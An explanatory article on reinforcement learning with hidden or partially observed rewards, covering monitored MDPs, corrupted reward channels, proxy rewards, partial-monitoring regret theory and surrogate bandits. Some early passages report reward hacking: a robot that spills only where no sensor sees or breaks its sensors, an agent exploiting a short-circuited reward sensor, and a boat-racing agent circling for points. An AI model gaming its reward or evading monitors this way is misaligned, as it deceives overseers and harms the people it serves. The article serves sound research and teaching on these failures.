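# Learning what to optimise when the true reward is hidden: partial monitoring and proxy rewards in sequential decisions

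## Acting for a reward that cannot be fully seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and earns a number, called the reward, that measures how good the action was. Textbook methods assume that the agent sees this number after every action, but often it cannot. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose chores are scored by the homeowner and by sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while the owner is out and no sensor covers the spot, it receives no penalty, even though the spill is bad and the owner would have penalised it if present.

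The true reward is the score that expresses what the designer wants, whether or not the agent can see it. Here, it is the score the owner would have given. Penalising the robot later, when the owner walks in on a wet floor, may not be enough to make the usual method work. Parisi and colleagues point out that the water may dry first, or the robot may come to spill only where the owner will not notice. Even when a late penalty does arrive, the robot has to work out which of many earlier actions caused it. A robot has learned the wrong thing if it treats silence as approval, or if it learns to avoid or break the sensors.

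What can an agent learn about a true reward that it sees only sometimes, incorrectly or never, and when does using a substitute reward lead to worse results? To answer these questions, we first need to define some terms.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state, which for the robot might include its location, what it is carrying and whether the floor is wet. The agent picks an action, and the process then generates a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. As Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, this condition can always be met by taking the entire history as the state, though that state may be too large to use. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action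 in each state.

The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Most work discounts this sum by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This keeps an endless sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Gazi and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues for one more step, so 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

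The simplest case has a single state and is called a bandit, after the slot machine. The agent pulls one of several arms, collects a reward and faces the same choice again. Its choices don't change the situation it faces later, so the only difficulty is finding out which arm gives the most reward. In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees some information in each round, such as the features of the next patient in a clinical trial, but its choice of treatment still doesn't affect which patient comes next.

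Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy or action in hindsight. In a bandit, it is the total reward the best arm would have given over all rounds minus the total from the chosen arms. For longer problems, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, compare the agent's true reward with that of an optimal policy that knows which environment it is in. Because regret counts only true reward, an agent whose readings are missing or wrong cannot calculate its own regret from them, and it may be doing badly with no sign of it in its data.

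### Return as reward weighted by visits

Much of the later theory rests on a second way of writing the return. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition that amounts to

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

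where $P_\pi$ is the probability of an event when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to one. Scaled by the same factor, the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$ is

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

A house with two rooms is enough to check this. Suppose the reward is 3 in the kitchen and −3 in the hall, and $\gamma$ is one half. A robot that starts in the kitchen and changes rooms at every step has a discounted return of 3 − 1.5 + 0.75 − 0.375 + … = 2. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives a scaled return of 1.

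The return can also be computed from the visits to each room. The kitchen visits carry weights 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 4/3, and the hall visits carry 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 2/3. Multiplying both sums by $1-\gamma = 1/2$ gives occupancies of 2/3 and 1/3. The weighted sum of the rewards, 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × (−3), is again 1. Some papers, including *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), leave out the factor $1-\gamma$ and use the raw counts, which changes the scale of the return but not the ranking of policies.

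The formula separates how often the agent visits each place, which it can count, from what each place is worth, which it may not know. Suppose the hall has no sensor, and call its reward *x*. Changing rooms is worth 2 + *x*/3, while staying in the kitchen is worth 3. If *x* cannot exceed 3, the robot can stay in the kitchen and lose nothing by not knowing *x*. If *x* could be 6, changing rooms could be worth 4, and the robot could not learn which policy is better however long it spent in the hall. So a hidden reward matters only when its possible values would change which policy is best.

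### Four ways a reward can be hidden

The spilled water is a case of a missing reward. The agent gets a true score at some steps and nothing at others, and it can tell which is which. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room, so the scores stop but the task stays the same. They add that instruments may cover only part of a site and that supervisors may never be available in the evening. The problem is whether the agent can eventually see every reward that matters by going to the right place or asking at the right time, and how it should treat the rewards it will never see. Formal models of this problem add a monitor, a process that determines which rewards the agent sees.

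A misread reward is harder to notice than a missing one, because the agent still receives a number. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot for which standing in the shower short-circuits the reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Random noise would be a milder problem, since errors in both directions cancel over many readings, but the shower always inflates the reward, so taking more readings there doesn't help. The problem is then to determine which readings the agent can trust, and what it would need to know beforehand or learn from another source to identify the false ones.

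When no sensor measures what matters and nobody can write it down as a formula, engineers often turn to human judgement. A person picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and a learned function, the reward model, assigns rewards that fit many such picks. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, sets out the usual assumption that a person prefers stretch $h$ to stretch $h'$ with probability $\sigma(G(h)-G(h'))$, where $G$ is the sum of rewards within a stretch and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into even odds and a large one into near certainty.

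Inferring a reward from people's preferences between clips can go wrong because people look ahead. Someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure will prefer a clip in which it walks towards the treasure over one in which it walks away, even though neither clip contains any reward. The fitted model then assigns reward to the approach itself. Van Roy traces a known failure to this. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the trained policy got stuck at the top of the ladder. Inferring a reward therefore raises the problem of partial identifiability, which concerns how many different reward functions fit the judgements equally well and whether they imply different best policies.

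In the remaining case, the designer writes down something measurable in place of the goal, with no faulty instrument or misunderstanding involved. Chess needs no such substitute, since 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what a player wants. Driving does need one, because many of the things a self-driving car's reward would have to weigh are hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues list arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws among them. In the traffic simulator they study, the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time and the substitute is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but a designed substitute like this one may stop tracking the true reward once a policy optimises it alone.

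These cases overlap. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets while losing every race. Everitt and colleagues model this as a corrupted reading. Skalse and colleagues give it as an example of optimising a poor substitute, and they regard the two descriptions as equivalent. That seems right mathematically, but the descriptions suggest different remedies. Someone who blames a bad reading would check it against another source, while someone who blames a bad formula would look for a better one or optimise less aggressively.

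### Hidden states and sparse rewards

A hidden reward is easy to confuse with a hidden state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only a partial or noisy view of the state. For example, a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and one view may fit several locations. The agent usually still receives the reward. When the reward is hidden instead, the robot knows exactly where it is and can explore at will, but cannot judge how good its actions were. One can legitimately model this as a POMDP by treating the unknown reward function as a hidden part of the state, but doing so obscures the fact that the agent is ignorant only of the reward. Some problems hide both the state and the reward.

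A sparse reward is nearly always zero, as in a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. This makes learning slow, but, as *Beyond Optimism* (2024) stresses, the agent sees every one of those zeros. When a reward is hidden, the agent gets no reading of its value.

Parisi and colleagues show what goes wrong when an agent treats them alike. Their example has three states in a row, A, B and C. A round trip between B and C gives rewards of −1 one way and +1 the other, for a total of zero. A round trip between A and B gives −10 one way and +2 the other, for a total of −8. At each move the agent can ask to see the reward without penalty. If it records zero whenever it does not ask, it can ask only on the +2 move between A and B, record a gain of 2 per round trip, and end up preferring the worst loop available.

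### Two meanings of "proxy reward"

The literature uses "proxy reward" in two senses. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), it is the reward a designer writes down for the agent, hoping the resulting behaviour will score well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues use the term similarly, as do Laidlaw and colleagues, who include rewards learned from data. Papers on monitors use it for whatever the monitor shows the agent at a given step. Kazemipour and colleagues also assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it either reveals the true reward or hides it. Their proxy, nearly the opposite of the first kind, therefore equals the true reward whenever the agent sees it.

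From here on, "proxy reward" means an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, written by hand or learned from data. The observed reward is what a monitor or sensor shows at a given step. Reward hacking roughly means scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the true one, though formal definitions differ.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function and any pattern of misreading is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. A proof cannot settle whether real sensors fail in such arbitrary ways. The researchers find the result unsurprising and take it as a reason to specify how readings relate to true rewards.

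Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. In the basic design, which *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) follows, researchers train an agent on a proxy reward and then score it on the true one. They must have the true reward as a formula, so it is hidden only from the agent, and the formula is their own choice of what to count as good. Whether it captures the intended concept is a question of construct validity. Another common concern is external validity, whether a result holds beyond the setting studied. Gazi and colleagues note that an agent beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo with the help of a highly realistic simulator and a task that barely changed between uses. Systems that deal with people's health often have neither advantage.

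Tests of language models have a similar gap. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in deployment from a test: there must be enough data to tell a real difference from chance, the test inputs must resemble those in use, and a pass must reflect more than the model having learned to pass the test.

Observing deployed systems avoids the problem of artificial settings and can show that a failure harms people outside the laboratory. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, cite recommender systems whose hand-designed rewards made things worse for users. Observation is much less able to show what caused a failure, because there is seldom a second copy of the system running on a better reward for comparison. Nobody has the true reward written down, so anyone who claims that it fell must first find another way to measure it.

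## Theory of when feedback reveals the best action

A bandit learner sees the reward of every action it takes. Partial monitoring drops that assumption but keeps the rest of the bandit problem, so it is the simplest setting in which to ask whether an agent that never sees its reward can still learn which action is best. For games with finitely many actions and outcomes, theorists have now fully worked out how fast regret grows.

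### Loss tables and signal tables

Work on partial monitoring usually uses losses, which are rewards with the sign flipped. A finite game consists of two tables, each with one row per action and one column per outcome. The loss table gives the loss $L(a,i)$ of action $a$ when the outcome is $i$, and the signal table gives the symbol $\Phi(a,i)$ that the learner sees. The learner knows both tables from the start. In each round, the learner picks a row while the environment picks a column. The learner then sees the symbol but not the outcome or the loss.

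*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives the example of a seller who can ask $1, $2 or $3 for a product and learns only whether the customer buys it. If the customer buys at $1, the seller may have lost nothing, or may have lost $2 because the customer would have paid $3. The seller sees a "yes" in both cases, so it doesn't know the loss even for the price it chose.

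The usual measure of a game's difficulty is its minimax regret, which is the regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible sequence of outcomes:

$$R_n^*=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i_1,\dots,i_n}\left(\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{n}L(A_t,i_t)-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{n}L(a,i_t)\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $A_t$ is its action in round $t$, and $n$ is the number of rounds. If $R_n^*$ grows more slowly than $n$, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single action. If $R_n^*$ grows in proportion to $n$, the learner's average loss may stay above that of the best action by a fixed amount, however long it plays.

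### Three email filters

In this example, a learner either delivers or bins each email. Its loss is 1 if it delivers spam or bins a legitimate email, and 0 otherwise. The three versions below differ in what the learner sees after each decision, and one also lets it ask the user.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Signal when the reader reports | Signal when the filter can ask | Signal with no feedback |
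|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | true label | nothing | nothing |
| Bin | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | not available | true label | not available |

In the reporting game, accepting an item reveals its quality and rejecting it does not. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, describe the same structure with an orchard that can sell each apple or taste it. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten, but the orchard can't sell an apple it has tasted. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a recent version in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*. A service can answer a prompt with a cheap language model or pay to query a stronger one, and it must query the stronger one to find out whether the cheap model's answer was right.

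In the asking game, neither guess gives any feedback, and the only way to learn is to pay the user to label an email.

Learning is impossible if the learner cannot ask whether an email is spam. This follows from considering two worlds, one where every email is spam and one where every email is legitimate. The learner receives the same blank signals in both, so it behaves the same way in both. Whatever it does with an email, it loses 1 in exactly one of the two worlds, so its expected losses over $n$ emails add up to $n$ across the two worlds. Its expected loss is therefore at least $n/2$ in at least one of them, while the best fixed action there loses nothing.

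### Neighbouring actions and observability

A general rule for sorting games has to say which comparisons between actions matter and where the information for them comes from.

Two actions are neighbours if the best choice switches directly from one to the other as the mix of outcomes gradually changes. In the filter games, let $p$ be the fraction of spam. Delivering loses $p$ per email on average and binning loses $1-p$, so the best choice switches from delivering to binning as $p$ passes one half, which makes them neighbours. Asking at a loss of 1 is never best, because the better of the other two actions loses at most one half.

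Formally, the cell of action $a$ is the set of outcome mixes $u$ for which it is optimal:

$$C_a=\Big\{u:\ \sum_i u_i\big(L(a,i)-L(b,i)\big)\le 0\ \text{ for every action } b\Big\}.$$

Two actions are neighbours if their cells both have full dimension and share a boundary one dimension lower. With two outcomes, the cells are intervals and the boundary is a point.

A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours by combining signals from all its actions, including bad ones. It is locally observable if signals from the two neighbours are enough, together with any other actions that are also optimal along their shared boundary. The formal condition for neighbours $a$ and $b$ is that there is a function $v$ of actions and signals such that

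$$\sum_c v\big(c,\Phi(c,i)\big)=L(a,i)-L(b,i)\quad\text{for every outcome } i.$$

Local observability also requires $v$ to be zero for every action outside the neighbourhood just described. To estimate the loss difference, the learner can pick its action $A$ at random, choosing each action $c$ with probability $P_c>0$, and compute $v(A,\Phi)/P_A$, which equals the difference on average.

For the filter, the loss from delivering minus the loss from binning is $+1$ when the email is spam and $-1$ when it is legitimate. In the reporting game, we can set $v$ to $+1$ when delivery reveals spam, $-1$ when it reveals a legitimate email, and zero for binning. These values use feedback only from delivering, which is one of the two neighbouring actions, so the game is locally observable. In the asking game, the same values must be assigned to the answers to questions. Asking is never optimal, so the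 game is globally observable but not locally observable. With no feedback, the left-hand side is the same number for both outcomes and cannot equal both $+1$ and $-1$.

The condition concerns differences between the actions' losses because the learner doesn't need to know the losses themselves. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) note in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* that in some easy games the learner can find the best action even though it cannot estimate the loss of each one.

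The difficulty of the game also depends on the loss from asking. If this loss is more than 1/2, the game remains hard. If it is 0.3, for example, asking is the best action whenever the fraction of spam is between 0.3 and 0.7. Delivering and binning are then no longer neighbours of each other, but each is a neighbour of asking, so the game becomes easy. If asking incurs no loss, the learner can always ask and have no regret.

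### The classification theorem

The theorem states that every finite game belongs to one of four classes:

$$R_n^*\ \text{ is }\ \begin{cases}0 & \text{if no two actions are neighbours (trivial),}\\ \text{of order } n^{1/2} & \text{if neighbours exist and the game is locally observable (easy),}\\ \text{of order } n^{2/3} & \text{if it is globally but not locally observable (hard),}\\ \text{linear in } n & \text{otherwise (hopeless).}\end{cases}$$

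Nothing lies between these rates. A finite game cannot have minimax regret of order $n^{0.6}$, for example.

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced finite games with this notion of regret in 2001 and proved that regret is either linear or at most about $n^{3/4}$. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lowered the $n^{3/4}$ bound to $n^{2/3}$ and showed that regret in the asking game must grow at that rate. Antos and colleagues then identified the four classes and sorted almost all two-outcome games into them. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Bartók and colleagues extended the result in 2011 to any finite number of outcomes, provided that the outcomes are drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

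By 2014 Bartók and colleagues had covered nearly all games in which an adversary chooses the outcomes. The remaining games had "degenerate" actions, which can tie for best but are never the only best action, though they may still be informative. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered these games too and corrected errors in the earlier proofs. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), they also removed a logarithmic factor from the rate for easy games.

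Antos and colleagues give a quick test for games with two outcomes, where every action either reveals the outcome completely or reveals nothing. They order the actions that can be best by their loss under one outcome. Apart from degenerate cases, the game is easy if no two adjacent actions in this order are both uninformative.

### Why the hard rate is higher

A simple strategy for the asking game is to ask about $m$ emails and then commit to whichever guess looks better. The questions cost about $m$. The learner's estimate of the spam fraction is then off by roughly $1/\sqrt m$. If the true fraction is much further than that from one half, the learner almost certainly commits to the right guess. If it is closer, the learner may commit to the wrong one and lose up to about $1/\sqrt m$ on each later email. Its total regret is therefore about

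$$m+\frac{n}{\sqrt m}.$$

Asking more questions raises the first term and lowers the second. They balance when $m^{3/2}=n$, so $m$ should be about $n^{2/3}$, and the regret is of the same order. Against an adversary, the learner has to ask its questions at random times, but the same trade-off applies. This calculation gives the regret of only one strategy, but the lower bounds of Cesa-Bianchi, Bartók and their colleagues show that no strategy can achieve a better rate.

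In the reporting game, gathering information adds less regret as the learner learns more. After $t$ informative rounds, the learner is uncertain only between actions whose losses differ by about $1/\sqrt t$, so trying the worse one adds about $1/\sqrt t$ of regret. Summed over $n$ rounds, this is about $2\sqrt n$. In the asking game, a question adds the same regret whenever the learner asks it.

Over a million emails, ignoring constants, the regret is about 1,000 in an easy game (0.001 per email) and 10,000 in a hard one (0.01 per email). Average regret in a hard game falls only as $n^{-1/3}$, so reaching 0.001 per email takes about a billion emails.

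### The same feedback can suit one goal and not another

Search engines and recommender systems rank items, but paying people to judge every item's relevance is too expensive. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) studies a learner that repeatedly ranks $m$ items and sees relevance scores only for the $k$ items it ranked highest. The paper compares several ways of scoring a ranking.

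The game is easy for every $k$ if the score counts how many relevant items are in the first few places, but if it counts pairs in the wrong order, the game is hard unless the learner sees the scores of all but one item. With ten items, regret grows as $n^{2/3}$ when the learner sees eight scores per round and as $n^{1/2}$ when it sees nine. Chaudhuri and Tewari showed earlier that some normalised versions of these scores are hopeless when the learner sees only the top item. So an engineer cannot judge whether the amount of feedback is adequate without specifying the true reward.

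### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem describes how regret grows with $n$ but gives little information about the constant in front, which Lattimore and Szepesvári describe as poorly understood. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) gives an example in which the learner sees a blend of its own action's loss, with weight $\varepsilon$, and the average loss of all actions, with weight $1-\varepsilon$. The game is easy for any positive $\varepsilon$, since subtracting two such readings cancels the average. But with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner has to multiply the result by 100 to recover the true difference in loss. This also multiplies any noise by 100, so an easy game of this kind could be worse in practice than a hard game with clear signals.

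Whether the number of outcomes is finite also matters. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite a result by Lattimore that, with infinitely many outcomes, the regret exponent can take any value from 1/2 to 1.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the learner has correct tables. In the filter games, the learner knows exactly what each signal implies about its loss, but the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower does not. If the tables are wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing about the true loss. It also covers only single-state problems, so many-step problems need further theory.

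In hopeless games, the learner can be judged by a weaker standard. Rustichini, who began this line of work in 1999, and several later authors compare the learner with the best result that its feedback makes achievable. A learner that meets this standard may still do much worse than the best action.

### Separate features for reward and observation

Finite tables can become unmanageable. A bandit with 20 arms that each pay 0 or 1 needs a column for every combination of payments, which is more than a million columns. Linear partial monitoring replaces the tables with vectors. An unknown vector $\theta$ describes the environment, and each action $a$ has a known reward feature $\phi_a$ and a known observation matrix $M_a$. Taking the action earns a hidden reward and produces a visible observation:

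$$\text{reward}=\langle\phi_a,\theta\rangle,\qquad \text{observation}=M_a\theta+\text{noise}.$$

In an ordinary linear bandit, the reward and the observation use the same features. Here they can use different features, so a low-reward action may reveal a lot while a high-reward one reveals nothing. The learner can compare actions $a$ and $b$ if $\phi_a-\phi_b$ is a linear combination of rows of the observation matrices. Global observability allows rows from the matrices of all actions, while local observability allows only those from actions that could still be optimal. With finitely many actions, the same four classes appear.

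Comparisons between items fit this model well. Kirschner and colleagues describe a learner that picks two items, earns the sum of their rewards and sees only a noisy measurement of the difference between those rewards. To find out whether item $a$ beats item $b$, it picks both. Its reward is then halfway between what it would earn by picking $a$ twice and by picking $b$ twice, so it loses little reward when both are serious candidates for the best item, and the game is easy. If the learner can compare only certain pairs, it may have to compare two good items through a chain of poor ones, which can make the game hard. If no chain connects them, it cannot learn which is better.

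### Why optimism fails

Many bandit algorithms are optimistic. They choose the action with the highest reward that the data still allow, so they either do well or learn that the action was worse than hoped. Optimism fails when the only informative action is known to be poor. In the asking game, asking always gives a loss of 1, while either guess might give a smaller loss, so an optimistic learner never asks. If it starts by delivering and every email is spam, it keeps delivering forever. Thompson sampling draws a plausible environment at random and takes the best action for it. It also fails, because asking is not the best action in any environment. Experiments in a small corridor world show a related failure.

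Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, use a method that weighs regret against information. For each action, it computes a cautious estimate $\Delta(a)$ of the regret, taking the worst case among the environments that fit the data, and a measure $I(a)$ of how much the observation would reduce uncertainty about $\theta$. It then chooses the probabilities $\mu$ with which to take each action so as to minimise

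$$\frac{\Delta(\mu)^2}{I(\mu)},$$

where $\Delta(\mu)$ and $I(\mu)$ are averages under those probabilities. An action with high regret can still be worth taking occasionally if it is informative enough.

In the asking game, suppose the estimated regret is $\delta$ for the better-looking guess and 0.5 for asking, and only asking is informative. If the learner asks with probability $q$, the ratio is proportional to $((1-q)\delta+0.5q)^2/q$, which is smallest at $q=\delta/(0.5-\delta)$. The learner therefore asks about a quarter of the emails when $\delta=0.1$, and about one in 49 when $\delta=0.01$. Since $\delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ after $m$ questions, the number of questions grows to about $n^{2/3}$ over $n$ emails, which matches the earlier balance. Kirschner and colleagues prove that the method reaches the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, in every class with finitely many actions,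 without being told which class it is in.

Kirschner and colleagues also extend the method to problems with contexts, such as the customer the learner is serving. If only some customers answer surveys, the learner can survey them and use what it learns to serve the rest, as long as the same $\theta$ governs both groups. That is a strong assumption, since people who answer surveys may want different things from people who don't.

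### Buying the true outcome after seeing a surrogate

In medicine, a surrogate outcome is a kind of proxy reward, a quick measurement that stands in for a slower or more expensive one. For example, a phone can record whether someone walked after a prompt, but effects on health are harder to assess. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) studies a contextual bandit in which the learner acts, always sees the surrogate, and then decides whether to observe the true outcome too. It can observe at most $B$ true outcomes in $T$ rounds, and its regret depends only on the true outcome.

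The Audited Surrogate Bandit sets the probability of obtaining each patient's true outcome based on whether that outcome would help choose between the candidate policies and how uncertain it remains after the surrogate is observed. If all the candidate policies would take the same action for a patient, the outcome does not help choose between them.

The surrogate also supplies a prediction $h$ of the true outcome $Y$. If the learner buys $Y$ with probability $\rho$, it records $h+(Y-h)/\rho$ when it buys and $h$ when it doesn't. With a prediction of 0.7, a true outcome of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1, the learner records 0.7 nine times in ten and −1.3 once in ten, which averages to the correct 0.5. A poor prediction makes learning noisier but does not bias it towards the surrogate, provided the learner has some chance of buying whenever the outcome matters.

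Lee and Kosorok construct a problem in which it matters a lot when the learner buys the true outcome. One of two actions is better, and the surrogate is a coin flip unrelated to which one. When the coin shows 0, the true outcome is 1/2 for both actions. When it shows 1, which happens with probability $q$, the true outcome is 1 for the better action and 0 for the other. The learner can therefore use the surrogate to tell when buying the true outcome would identify the better action.

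A learner that sees the coin before acting can wait for the first 1, query the outcome in that round, and choose correctly from then on. The wait lasts about $1/q$ rounds, each wrong action during it adds $q$ to the expected regret, and the learner's initial choice is wrong half the time. Its expected regret is therefore at most 1/2, regardless of the number of rounds.

A learner that must decide whether to observe an outcome before seeing the coin can use all $B$ of its observations on uninformative rounds. If each round is informative with probability $q=1/(2B)$, the learner has at least an even chance of never observing an informative outcome, and its worst-case regret is at least $T/(8B)$. For a million rounds and 100 observations, this lower bound is 1,250, compared with 1/2 for a learner that sees the coin first.

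This example is extreme, and in general seeing the surrogate first cannot remove the extra regret caused by scarce outcomes. Up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the numbers of actions and policies, the method guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T\,(1+\sqrt{T/B})$. When $B$ is small, this is about $T/\sqrt B$, the same as the $n/\sqrt m$ in the asking game. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can avoid the dependence on $\sqrt{T/B}$ in the worst case.

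Lee and Kosorok also tested the method on KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app. It has nearly complete records of how a group of users responded to a set of videos, so the researchers could score choices the learner didn't make. In each of 22,417 rounds, the learner chose one of five videos. The surrogate was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds, and the true outcome was the share of the video watched, capped at 1. They compared the method with an otherwise identical version that ignored the surrogate when deciding what to buy.

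The full method had the clearest advantage when it could buy 4–8% of outcomes, or roughly 900 to 1,800. With a 2% budget, the initial phase used most of the purchases and left few for the method to choose. With larger budgets, both versions saw enough outcomes that choosing them carefully mattered less. At some budgets, the full method had lower regret during the run, but its final policy had about the same value as the other version's.

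This is modest support for using a surrogate to decide what to measure. The researchers had fitted the model linking surrogate to outcome on separate KuaiRec data, an advantage a new system might not have. Watching more of a video is also an imperfect sign that the user benefited from it, so the "true" outcome in this test is itself a proxy for a benefit nobody measured. The theory also assumes that measuring an outcome changes only what the learner knows. If a patient behaves differently after a health check, measuring affects later rounds, and the learner has to plan over many steps.

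## Theory of decision processes with a monitor

An agent that acts over many steps has to decide when and where to observe its reward, and observing may change what happens next. The simplest model of this choice is active reinforcement learning, in which the agent can take a fixed penalty to see the reward of its current action. The monitored MDP replaces the penalty with a second process that has its own states, actions and rewards.

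### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose an action at each step and also decide whether to query, which means paying a cost $c>0$ to see that action's reward. If $q_t$ is 1 when the agent queries and 0 when it does not, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_t\left(r_t-c\,q_t\right),$$

where $r_t$ counts whether or not the agent sees it. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient, but patients get better or worse whether or not a doctor evaluates them. If 200 patients have shown only a tiny difference between the treatments, another evaluation may no longer be worth the money.

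With a single state, this is a hard partial monitoring game like the asking game, since paying to see a reward is never the best action. If each query costs $c$, the same trade-off gives about $(n/c)^{2/3}$ queries over $n$ rounds and regret of order $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learner can achieve a better rate. Multiplying the cost by eight therefore cuts the number of queries to a quarter and doubles the regret.

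### Why queries come early

A query is useful only if it improves later choices, so its value depends on how many choices remain. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A second arm's reward is also fixed, but the agent doesn't know whether it is 1 (probability 1/4) or 0.2 (probability 3/4). The second arm's expected reward is 0.4, so an agent that never queries takes the first arm.

Trying the second arm once lowers expected reward by 0.1, and seeing the result costs a further $c$. The agent then takes whichever arm is better and earns 0.625 per round on average, which is 0.125 more than before. If $c$ is 2.4, the total cost is 2.5, so the query raises the total expected return only if more than 20 rounds follow it.

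If only 15 rounds would follow, the agent doesn't query, so it learns nothing. In the next round it faces the same decision with 14 rounds to follow, and the query is worth even less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the optimal strategy in a bandit is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that a learner loses nothing by using only such two-phase strategies, even when the fee differs between arms.

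Deciding when to stop querying is harder if the rewards are noisy. One more query seldom changes which arm looks best, so an agent that values queries one at a time will judge the next one worthless and stop too soon. It has to estimate the value of a series of queries instead.

With several states, the agent may also have a reason to wait. It sees the states for free, so it can find out where its actions lead before it pays for any rewards. Krueger and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for how often to query an action $a$ in a state $s$:

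$$N(s,a)=\frac{k\,E\,V(s,a)}{c},$$

where $E$ is the number of repetitions of the task that remain, $V(s,a)$ is the estimated gain per repetition from knowing that reward, and $k$ is a constant that sets how eagerly the agent queries. With $k=1$ and a fee of 10, a reward worth 0.5 per repetition to know would justify five queries with 100 repetitions left and one query with 20 left.

A reward that cannot affect the choice of policy is not worth querying, however small the query cost. Every game of chess begins from the same board, so a reward for that position adds the same amount to every policy's return. In terms of the occupancy measure, a state's reward matters to the choice between two policies only if they visit that state at different rates. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems. In Late Fork, a single path leads to one choice at the end, so the agent should query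 only the rewards at that choice. In Early Fork, the choice comes at the start and every later reward lies on one branch or the other, so all of them are worth querying. An agent that queries every state equally often wastes most of its queries in Late Fork.

### Building the monitored MDP

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the supervisor is always available, that the penalty for asking never changes, and that every request immediately produces a correct score. The homeowner in the spilled-water example meets none of these conditions. In the monitored MDP, Parisi and colleagues drop these assumptions by modelling the supervisor as a process in its own right.

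The environment is an ordinary MDP with state $s^e$, action $a^e$ and true reward $r^e$. The monitor has its own state $s^m$, which might record whether the owner is home or how much charge a camera has left. At each step, the agent chooses both an environment action and a monitor action $a^m$, such as asking for a score or doing nothing. The monitor's next state depends on both states and both actions, so a household robot can change what it will see by moving around the house. The monitor also gives a reward $r^m$ that depends on $s^m$ and $a^m$. This reward is often negative but can be positive.

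The last piece is the monitor function $M$, which determines the observed reward:

$$\hat r^e_t=M(r^e_t,s^m_t,a^m_t).$$

The result is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means there is no reading. The agent sees both states, the monitor reward, and $\hat r^e_t$.

*Beyond Optimism* gives an example with a corridor that has a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. A button in the corridor switches the monitor on and off. Active reinforcement learning fits the same format:

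| Piece | Active reinforcement learning | Corridor with a button |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor states | only one | on, off |
| Monitor actions | query, do not query | push, do not push |
| Monitor reward | $-c$ for each query | −1 for each step while on |
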